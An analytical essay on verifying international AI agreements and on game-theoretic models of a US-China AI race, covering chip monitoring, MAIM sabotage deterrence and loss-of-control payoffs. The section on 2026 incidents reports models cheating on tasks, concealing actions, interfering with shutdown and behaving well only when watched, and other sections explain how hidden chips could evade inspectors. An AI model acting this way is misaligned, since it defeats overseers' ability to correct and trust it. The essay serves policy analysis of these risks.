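Realists say that an AI agreement would bind only the party that keeps it. They are right if the other parties never discover a violation, discover it too late, or discover it in time and do nothing. The Soviet germ weapons programme stayed hidden for years under a treaty that did not provide for inspectors, but the main proposals for limiting AI do. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, the political feasibility of such agreements can depend on how well each state can tell whether the others are complying.

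### What inspectors could see

Compute is the easiest thing to check. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisory board, lists it among the most promising targets for verification because frontier AI requires it. The chips are expensive and specialized, and only a few factories can make them.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of verification methods, concludes that satellites could still find most sites with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, because they need a lot of electricity and distinctive cooling equipment. Smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings, and the search becomes intractable as size falls. Using satellite images, permits and company documents, Epoch AI has located the sites of only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Governments should be able to locate more, since Epoch was looking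 for the largest sites and had no secret intelligence.

Counting chips as they leave the factory would make the search for hidden chips much easier. If inspectors can keep every new chip out of secret sites, they need to search only once, when the agreement begins.

Algorithms are much harder to monitor because a better training method needs no building or power supply. It also lets a cheater do more with the same chips.

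### A draft agreement with very low limits

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty that would halt AI progress, possibly for decades. MIRI is a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition, and each could independently check the other's compliance.

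The draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the ban would cover training runs of a size that developers have already completed. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

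To find existing chips, governments would combine sales records, power monitoring, surprise inspections, whistleblowers and spying. Inspectors would then have continuing physical access to the chips. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods describes inspectors counting chips, checking for tampering and setting up cameras.

A rough calculation shows why the limit on unmonitored chips is so low. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second. The table shows how long different numbers of chips would take to complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations, and how long they would take to produce an equally capable model four years later if algorithms kept improving.

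| Hidden chips | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for an equally capable model four years later |
|---|---|---|
| **16** | 2 years | 9 days |
| **1,000** | 12 days | 3 hours |
| **10,000** | 28 hours | 21 minutes |

These times assume that every chip works at full speed, so real runs would take perhaps two or three times as long. Even so, a site just large enough for satellites to find could break the limit within days. Satellites alone cannot enforce a limit this low, so inspectors would have to account for nearly every chip.

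The last column uses an estimate, cited by Scher and colleagues, that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. A single invention can reduce it by more than that. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven.

For this reason the draft also bans research that leads toward superintelligence or undermines verification. Governments would enforce the ban through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence gathering. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The research ban is probably the weakest part of the draft, because a researcher can work on a forbidden idea with little equipment that an inspector would notice.

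### Plan A and the hidden half percent

The AI Futures Project published a more permissive design, Plan A, on July 9, 2026, as part of its scenario *AI 2040*. The scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, let AI advance under joint supervision, pause in 2035 at about the level of the best human experts, and move on to superintelligence in 2040.

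Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes how the two governments would verify compliance. They would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through customer records, and move almost all of them to data centers that the other side can audit. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop. It would have to distinguish running a finished model, which the agreement allows, from secretly training a new one. Training usually requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a model does, so inspectors could limit the connections between racks of chips. They could also rerun a random sample of the recorded work to check that it matched what the operator had declared.

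Plan A's designers expect some chips to escape detection. *Additional research for Plan A* estimates that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. In *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, one of the designers gives a median estimate of about 0.5 percent and thinks an American effort could hide a similar amount.

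Half a percent of the chips in Epoch AI's count would be about 100,000. A cheater could not safely keep them in one place, because satellites can find most sites a tenth that size. Even if spread over more than ten sites, the chips could complete the largest run the draft treaty permits in about three hours. Plan A can tolerate a hidden project of this size because its legal projects would be far ahead, with about 200 times as much compute. Astral Codex Ten reports that the group calculated a project with 1.5 percent of the world's compute would need more than a decade to reach runaway progress.

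That calculation depends partly on which algorithms secret projects can get. Plan A would make AI research public so that no company or government could hide a dangerous advance, but secret projects could read the research too. The designer estimates that 38 percent of all progress would reach them this way, compared with 7 percent under the strictest secrecy. He estimates an overall chance of about 20 percent that a secret project overtakes the projects in the deal or comes close enough to force them to act. These figures are judgments, and the group says its members had different intuitions about secret projects.

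A reader of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* objected that researchers might discover an algorithm so efficient that superintelligence no longer needs a large data center. Another asked what would happen if both governments had such an algorithm and could each run it in secret. Counting chips would then no longer verify compliance. Plan A is meant to delay this danger by slowing work on algorithms and getting most of its progress from added compute, which inspectors can monitor.

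### A model of the time left to respond

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models two countries, a leader and a follower, that agree to pause AI development. Gan finds that the time available to respond to a secret advance shrinks even while both countries comply.

The follower starts six months behind the leader. It can advance through its own research or by copying, which closes about 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month. Copying slows as the gap narrows, so the follower would need 12 months, not six, to catch a leader that stood still.

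During the pause neither country improves its AI, so the gap between them stays the same, but both keep adding chips and their compute doubles every six months. Under the square-root rule from the previous section, which Gan also uses, each year of waiting doubles the speed at which a country could do research if it broke the agreement. A follower that started cheating after 12 months would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that started after 24 months would catch up in 5.7. This catch-up time is the leader's response window, within which it has to discover the cheating and restart its own programme.

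The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. If only one advances, it gets 3.2 and its rival gets 0.6. If the leader discovers the cheating in time, it resumes racing, and both countries get 1. The follower therefore gains nothing by cheating if the leader has at least a 32 percent chance of catching it in time, because 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

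Suppose monitoring would expose a cheater at a rate of *m* per month, and the response window is *w* months. The chance of catching a cheater in time is then 1 − e^(−*mw*), which is at least 32 percent only if *m* is at least 0.383/*w*. Monitoring costs each country 27*m*, and a country will pay at most 1.5, the difference between pausing together and racing, so *m* cannot exceed 0.0556. Both conditions can be met only if the response window is at least 6.89 months.

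| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Cost of enough monitoring to deter cheating | Most each country will pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| **12** | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| **18** | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| **24** | 5.7 | 1.80 | 1.5 |

In this example, after month 18.9 both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections, even though inspectors could still deter cheating.

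Gan compares this problem with nuclear arms control. A 1989 American assessment of how to verify START, the treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, distinguished between collecting information, judging how much a violation matters, and having countermeasures ready in time. In the model of an AI pause, a fixed deadline for detection becomes inadequate. Finding a violation within ten months is soon enough at the start of the pause but too late a year later.

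### What the result depends on

The shrinking window follows from growing compute, but the date of 18.9 months comes mostly from Gan's illustrative numbers. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last through month 31.8. If it cost twice as much, the agreement could not begin. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the date would be month 10.9.

How long the agreement lasts also depends heavily on the share of the follower's progress that comes from copying. Gan sets this share at 81 percent in the main case. With the same six-month gap, the agreement lasts until month 8 if the share is 61 percent and until month 2.5 if it is 41 percent. The previous section's rough estimate, that about half of China's progress comes from American work, falls between 41 and 61 percent.

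In this game, a follower that catches up with the paused leader receives the cheater's payoff. But in Gan's own simulation, a leader that restarted only when the 36-month pause ended would still reach the most advanced level first, in month 39.6. If only reaching that level first counts, the follower's cheating would fail. The result therefore holds only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the cheater could use it for an attack.

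The model also assumes the cheater keeps its whole national research programme, as if inspectors had no control over its chips. If inspectors instead left the cheater with only a tenth of its usual research compute, its own research would run at about a third of the usual speed. Plan A's median estimate implies about that much compute if China has a tenth of the world's compute and normally uses half of it for research. By Gan's simplest formula, which ignores compute growth, the cheater would then need about 20 months to catch up instead of 12. If inspectors also kept new chips away from the secret project, its compute would not grow during the pause, so compute growth would no longer shorten the window.

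Good control of chips could remove much of the problem Gan describes. Even then, a government could take over its declared data centers and race openly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their draft, which lets existing chips keep running. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but the world could no longer use its present AI.

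### Whether anyone would act on a violation

Gan assumes that every finding is true and public, and that the honest country responds to it. Deterrence depends heavily on the second assumption. At the start of the pause, the most monitoring the countries will pay for gives a 49 percent chance of catching a cheater in time. Deterrence requires at least a 32 percent chance that the leader both catches the follower and responds. With that monitoring, the follower must therefore believe that the leader is at least 65 percent likely to act on what it finds. If the follower puts that chance below 32 percent, even perfect detection will not deter it.

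Evidence of cheating will often be ambiguous. Missing chips might be an accounting error, and a government that wants to avoid a confrontation can choose to believe that they are. Dodge and Hochberg's example of Germany's unpunished violations of the Treaty of Versailles supports the realist objection more strongly than any estimate of hidden chips does.

Fear of an AI race gives a government reason to sign a treaty, but it can also make the government less willing to enforce the treaty by racing. In Gan's model, the leader threatens to start racing again if the follower cheats. The main example gives a race between both countries a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. In a harsher version the chance is 80 percent, and the leader would rather let the follower cheat than race. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement works only from month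 6.1 to month 10.4.

Other responses may be more credible. Scher and colleagues propose starting with diplomacy and sanctions, after which countries could disrupt a forbidden project. Plan A would prepare for a breakdown by putting new American data centers in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, within easy reach of the rival country. If the deal collapsed, each owner would destroy its own machines before the other could seize them, and both would fall back on smaller reserves agreed in advance. A country would therefore gain less by cheating openly, but someone would still have to order the destruction, and both governments would first have to agree to leave their best computers exposed.

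Engineers can settle much of the dispute about detection. They can test whether monitoring equipment reliably distinguishes training from ordinary use, and the American and Chinese governments could hide chips on their own territory to see whether inspectors find them. *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests that research now could reduce both the cost of verification and the security worries it causes. Gan's monitoring cost does not include those worries. American and Chinese researchers are already studying the problem together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) examines what the two countries could verify jointly and where the limits lie.

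Tests cannot show whether a government will admit inspectors or punish a violator. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a proposal for monitoring known data centers, leaves out the search for unknown ones, partly because the solutions to that problem seem more political than technical. Plan A's designers estimate a 50 percent chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously weaken within ten years, while their colleague estimates a 20 percent chance that a secret project would succeed. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan assumes the political change it needs, and notes that its designers give it only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening. Scher and colleagues say that the will for their own proposed agreement does not yet exist.

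The weakest part of the realist objection is therefore the claim that nobody could detect a large violation, provided that inspectors get access and chips remain necessary. Realists have a much stronger case that governments might not respond to one.

It also assumes that the cheater can use what it builds. In Gan's example, a country that advances alone runs a 20 percent risk of catastrophe but still does better than by complying. If its leaders thought the risk was 34 percent, the payoff from cheating would fall from 3.2 to 2.5, the same as from complying, even if nobody caught them.

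## What realist arguments assume about controlling advanced AI

A state that wins an AI race, or cheats on an AI agreement, gains power only if it can control its AI. Two papers that assume rivalry between great powers reach different conclusions. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, predicts that states will sabotage any rival that seeks dominance through AI. *The Manhattan Trap*, which Katzke and Futerman published in December 2024, argues that the usual reasons for racing are better reasons for mutual restraint. Neither argument depends on governments putting humanity ahead of their own security.

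### Deterrence by sabotage

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the first paper's argument and answer its critics. They first claim that a state with the only superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than anyone else and might even defeat a nuclear deterrent. Its rivals could not rely on its promise to use this power peacefully. The most likely route to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors with almost no human oversight. A recursion could turn a lead of a few months into a decisive one, or it could leave nobody in control.

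A rival therefore has two reasons to want to stop the project early. If the owner keeps control, the rival may lose its independence, and if the owner loses control, everyone is in danger. Hendrycks and Khoja think the rival could succeed, because frontier AI depends on huge data centers that are hard to put underground, on fragile supply chains, and on companies with lax security. Sabotage could range from secretly spoiling a training run to destroying buildings.

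If each power can do this to the other, neither can expect a bid for dominance to succeed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack, MAIM threatens to disable a project before it is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They want governments to make the threat more stable by telling each other what would provoke sabotage, escalating in steps, and eventually relying on verification as well as spying.

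This prediction depends on rivals believing that AI could bring a sudden leap in power. It applies whether or not the builder would keep control of the AI, since a rival has reason to intervene either way.

### Objections to MAIM and the replies

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, doubts that the threat is believable. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. A state that reached superintelligence before the attack came could prevent it, so the threat might give states a reason to move faster. Mazarr fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each government watches the other for a moment of danger that nobody can define.

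Others make the same complaint about the missing threshold. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* concludes that the current proposal does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated AI research is a usable red line and that deterrence can work without an exact one. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also answer the objection that a recursion might finish within days or weeks, saying that most projections give it months or years, which would leave time to act.

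Full automation would still be hard for an outsider to detect. A foreign government would struggle to tell when the remaining human researchers stopped making a difference to the work.

Hendrycks and Khoja also say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. This is partly right, because a government that expects to lose its independence will consider sabotage with or without a doctrine. But a declared policy of sabotage gives both governments reason to prepare attacks sooner and to suspect that ordinary spying is the start of an attack.

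Mazarr disagrees most with the idea of a sudden leap. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, and to take years to turn into usable power. There would then be no single moment when one state could gain dominance or the other would have a reason to attack. He proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium" in which the two powers promise not to attack each other's AI, watch each other closely, keep up technically, and protect their societies against accidents and misuse. He concedes that leaders who expect a sudden leap might still act on that belief. A promise not to attack would be least convincing when leaders expect such a leap.

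If Mazarr is right, winning also brings a smaller advantage, because a rival has time to match each step. Nuclear weapons might limit that advantage too, if Fearon is right that deterrence will survive. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani told the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that if deterrence survives, even a state far ahead in AI could impose little on a nuclear-armed adversary.

### How the premises for racing favour restraint

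Katzke and Futerman accept the premises of the people they criticise, that the first superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this and care most about their own security. They then argue that a state would have to overcome three dangers in turn to benefit from winning the race to build it.

The first risk is war. If a superintelligence could cancel China's nuclear deterrent, Chinese leaders would see an American project to build one as a threat to their survival. They might try a limited attack with cyber or conventional weapons, hoping that the United States would not answer with a full nuclear strike. The United States could avoid this risk in only three cases. The first is that China does not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no reason to race. The second is that the project stays secret,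 but a project of that size would be very hard to hide. The third is that China thinks it has a good chance of winning, but it would think so only in a race so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

Espionage creates a similar problem. If Chinese spies can steal the work, the American lead disappears, but if they can't, China has more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is in general, but they argue that the assumptions behind the case for racing make it both worse and more likely. A system able to defeat the armed forces of great powers could also defeat those of the state that built it. To give a decisive advantage, it would also have to improve so quickly that no other AI could keep up, which would leave its builders very little time to notice that their old methods of control had stopped working. The risk therefore tends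 to grow with the expected military advantage, and a realist who expects a decisive advantage needs a separate argument for expecting a small risk.

The third danger is that the AI obeys, but only a few people. Whoever gave it orders, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have a decisive advantage over every other American institution. The argument that America defends liberal democracy by winning the AI race therefore assumes both that the AI will obey someone and that whoever it obeys will still answer to Congress and the courts.

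Katzke and Futerman think these dangers turn the race into a trust dilemma. In their view, the prospect of war and ruin might be enough to enforce an agreement without a special threat of force.

One of their own examples shows how this can fail. An American government thinks it has a 90 percent chance of controlling a superintelligence and a 10 percent chance of a disaster that threatens humanity. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one. Because it regards Chinese dominance as at least as bad as loss of control, it chooses the 10 percent risk over the 20 percent risk and builds. Its fear of disaster would restrain it only if it also expected China to be restrained, for example by an agreement that brought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 percent.

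### The "suicide region"

In January 2026 the Lowy Institute published *The Nuclear Fallacy*, an article arguing that no kind of deterrence will stop the AI race. The nuclear stalemate lasted because each side could retaliate after an attack. But the loser of an AI race might be locked out of its own networks before it knew the race was over, so neither side can risk waiting. Washington and Beijing could both know the technology was unsafe and still hurry to deploy it, a situation the article calls a "suicide region". Everyone would suffer the catastrophe, but only the winner would get the prize, so "the rational move is to ignore the risk".

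This objection is mostly ineffective against MAIM, because states would sabotage a rival's project before it succeeded and would not need to be able to retaliate afterwards. It is more serious for Katzke and Futerman, because if it is right, a shared danger restrains nobody.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a mathematical version. Let *V* be the value of winning, *I* the cost of deploying the AI, *D* the loss each state suffers in a catastrophe, and *π* the chance that the AI stays under control. In the simplest case the winner takes everything:

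- The state that deploys first expects *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*.
- The state that waits expects −(1 − *π*)*D*.

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. Deploying first is better whenever *V* is greater than *I*/*π*, however large *D* is. But deploying first has a positive expected value only when *V* is greater than (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. If *π* is 80 percent, *I* is 1 and *D* is 20, the thresholds are 1.25 and 6.25. When *V* is between them, in the suicide region, each state races to deploy a system even though it expects a loss from doing so. If *D* rises to 100, the first threshold stays at 1.25 and the second rises to 26.25, so a worse catastrophe widens the suicide region.

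The algebra is correct, but the catastrophe drops out of the calculation only because Tan assumes that the rival will deploy if the other state waits. If the rival would wait too, then waiting lowers the chance of catastrophe, because in Tan's model the chance of control rises with the time spent on safety research.

Control still affects the decision in this model, because a state receives *V* only if the AI obeys. If *π* fell from 80 to 10 percent, the first threshold would rise from 1.25 to 10. The racing states in Tan's model care about losing *V*, but the harm of a catastrophe gives them no reason to wait.

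One of Tan's remedies is to share the benefits. If the second state were sure to receive half, neither would gain by going first. But the loser would have to trust a far more powerful winner to share them, which raises the commitment problem again.

### Adding loss of control to the payoffs

The payoff table at the start (3 each for mutual restraint, 2 each for mutual racing, 5 for racing alone and 0 for the state left behind) assumed that both states could control what they built. Suppose instead that a race, whether by one state or both, ends in loss of control with probability *p*, and that this outcome is worth −10 to each state, including one that held back. The expected payoff from racing alone is then 5(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 5 − 15*p*. The table shows State A's expected payoffs.

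| Outcome | Formula | *p* = 0 | *p* = 10% | *p* = 20% | *p* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both restrain** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **A races alone** | 5 − 15*p* | 5 | 3.5 | 2 | −2.5 |
| **Both race** | 2 − 12*p* | 2 | 0.8 | −0.4 | −4 |
| **B races alone** | −10*p* | 0 | −1 | −2 | −5 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 5 − 15*p* by racing, so restraint is better once *p* is above 2/15, or about 13 percent. If B races, A gets 2 − 12*p* by racing and −10*p* by restraining, so racing is better by 2(1 − *p*), which is positive for every *p* below 1. Most of the danger is already there when B races, so A avoids little of it by holding back. Tan's formula has the same feature.

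Above 13 percent, then, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma. The danger makes cooperation possible without removing the fear of exploitation.

A needs much less trust in B as the danger grows. If A puts the chance that B will restrain itself at *q*, restraint is better for A when *q* is above 2(1 − *p*)/(13*p*). A would have to be 87 percent sure that B will restrain itself at a risk of 15 percent, 62 percent sure at a risk of 20 percent, and only 15 percent sure at a risk of 50 percent. This is why Katzke and Futerman, who assume a grave danger, can accept imperfect verification.

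In the RAND paper *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a similar result with a different model. Two countries each choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. One of them develops artificial general intelligence either way, so the model is closer to pacing than to a ban. Being first is worth *A*, being second is worth *B*, and if either country accelerates, both lose *c*. If *x* is the chance that a cautious country still beats an accelerating one, a country gains by accelerating against a cautious rival only when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*.

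Suppose first place is worth 10, second place is worth 2, and *x* is 25 percent. Acceleration then brings an expected gain of 2, so a shared loss above 2 makes mutual caution stable. Mutual acceleration remains stable too, as in the table above. Root (2026) also finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that accumulating existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

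### How far the 13 percent depends on the stakes

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, explains that the crossing point depends on how much a state gains by winning compared with how much it loses in a catastrophe, both relative to mutual restraint. In the table these amounts are 2 and 13, so the crossing point is 2/(2 + 13), or about 13 percent. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the crossing point is 10 percent.

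The essay is partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that an agreement makes no sense unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". Ash's figure would be right for a government that values victory as highly as it fears catastrophe. Raising the payoff for racing alone from 5 to 20, to represent the complete dominance that Aschenbrenner predicted, raises the threshold for an agreement from a 13 percent chance of doom to 57 percent. People who seem to disagree about the danger of AI can therefore be disagreeing about how much a winner would gain.

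The "guaranteed defeat" that the Lowy article describes makes an agreement more fragile, but it does not turn a trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma. If being left behind by a rival that keeps control were worth −8 to A instead of 0, the risk at which the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma would stay at 13 percent, because A doesn't face that outcome when B restrains itself. But at a risk of 20 percent, A would have to be 89 percent sure that B would restrain itself, instead of 62 percent.

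### When two racers are more dangerous than one

The calculation so far assumes that a race between two states is no more dangerous than a project by one. Two projects may well be more dangerous, because either system could escape and because competitors have less time for safety. If each racer runs a separate risk *p*, the chance that at least one loses control is 2*p* − *p*². If *p* is 20 percent, that chance is 36 percent. A then gets about −2.3 if it joins the race and −2 if it stays out.

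With this change, if *p* is above one in six (about 17 percent), A does better by holding back, even if it is certain that B is racing. The trust dilemma exists only when *p* is between 13 and 17 percent.

Whether this is realistic depends on what the first superintelligence does to the second. The main model in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes that the first can defeat or prevent any other, so only the winner's control matters. A second racer then adds danger only by making both hurry. If hurrying raised the total risk by half, restraint would be better in every case once a single racer's risk exceeded 25 percent. If it raised the risk by a quarter, the threshold would be 40 percent. In a discussion with readers, the essay's author accepts that pausing could become the best choice in every case if a loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe.

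Sabotage reduces the temptation to race alone, which is the other half of the problem. Suppose a rival has a chance *s* of stopping a lone racer's project in time, which leaves the racer with 1. With no risk of losing control, racing alone is worth 5 − 4*s*, so restraint is better when *s* is above 50 percent. With a 10 percent risk of losing control, that threshold falls to 20 percent. The dangers in the two papers reinforce each other. Even a realist who is certain that AI will obey may have reason to accept a mutual limit.

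The threat of sabotage is a much weaker deterrent when the rival is racing too. In an earlier essay, Mazarr and two RAND colleagues objected that a state that halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is destroyed. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage could still push a state determined to race towards less risky methods and make it spend resources on protection. These effects would slow the race but not stop it.

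### What the incidents of 2026 show about control

Developers do not fully control the AI systems they already have, as the July 2026 breach at OpenAI showed. Mazarr expected a series of such events, including some in which models cause harm that nobody intended. In tests by developers and outside researchers, models follow their instructions most of the time, but in some runs they cheat on a task, fail to report what they did, or interfere with an attempt to shut them down.

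A *p* of zero is therefore hard to defend, but this evidence doesn't establish what *p* is for a much stronger system. The tests mostly count broken rules, and people can usually notice and reverse the damage. If an agent breaks a rule once in 1,000 tasks, 10,000 tasks will produce about ten violations, and all ten might be harmless. In the table, loss of control means a failure that nobody can correct. The July breach was serious, but OpenAI was still able to pause its model training afterwards. Because the record contains no irreversible failures, nobody can use it to estimate how often they would happen.

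A method that controls today's models may not work on far more capable ones. Katzke and Futerman describe how an AI trained on well-chosen goals can still learn different ones and might seek power because power is useful for almost any goal. A stronger model might also recognise a test and behave well only while people are watching, so a falling rate of bad behaviour could mean that developers control the model better or that the model is hiding its bad behaviour. On the other hand, each incident lets developers study a failure while it is still small.

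Estimates from people who build AI do not settle the matter either. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more, Altman has said only that it is "not zero", and Hassabis has called it "definitely non-zero" and probably non-negligible. A 10 percent risk is just below the crossing in the table, but it would be exactly at the crossing if catastrophe were nine times as bad as winning is good. On these estimates, whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on small changes in the assumed stakes.

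### The realist answer

Realists can accept the calculation and reply that governments act on their own estimates of *p*, not its true value. Suppose Washington puts the risk at 20 percent and Beijing puts it at 5 percent. Beijing races because it expects 4.25 from racing while Washington holds back, compared with 3 from mutual restraint. Washington knows this and races too, because it expects −0.4 from racing and −2 from holding back. One government's low estimate of the risk is therefore enough to cause a race, even if the other government considers racing a terrible mistake.

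This is a strong point against relying on the danger alone, and Abraham and colleagues likewise treat a shared assessment of the risks as a condition for cooperation. But it does not show that China would be the unworried government. In 2026 Trump publicly dismissed the danger and Xi did not, though Xi gave up nothing by saying what he said. Evidence trusted by both governments, such as findings from joint studies of serious incidents, could bring their estimates of the danger closer together.

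Some supporters of racing also think that their own side is safer. Rival governments can both believe this, though at least one must be wrong. Tan calls the resulting incentive a "saviour premium". It equals *D*, the harm a catastrophe would do, multiplied by the difference between the chance a state gives itself of keeping control and the chance it gives its rival. If *D* is 10, and a state gives itself a 90 percent chance and its rival 70 percent, going first is worth an extra 2. The premium grows with *D*, so the people most afraid of a catastrophe can have the most reason to hurry. Tan finds versions of this reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Musk and Altman.

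The other realist answer is that a leading state can use its lead to work on safety. Suppose the risk is 20 percent today and each year of safety work halves it. A state with a one-year lead could reduce the risk to 10 percent and expect a payoff of 3.5 from racing alone, compared with 3 from mutual restraint. With a six-month lead, near the middle of the estimates for the United States, the risk would fall only to about 14 percent and the payoff from racing alone would be 2.9. A few more months of lead, or slightly faster progress on safety, could make racing alone the better choice.

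Amodei's September plan relies on a margin of this kind, and the realist is right that a careful leader is safer than a desperate follower. But the halving is an assumption, and the AI Futures Project doubts that even a year or two of work would be enough. The lead also has to last while the leader uses it for safety work. Katzke and Futerman argue from the realists' own premises that a lead long enough to buy much safety would look to Beijing like approaching American dominance, and *Superintelligence Strategy* expects sabotage at that point. Beijing has less reason to attack if it thinks it can still win, but a race that close leaves Washington little time for safety work.
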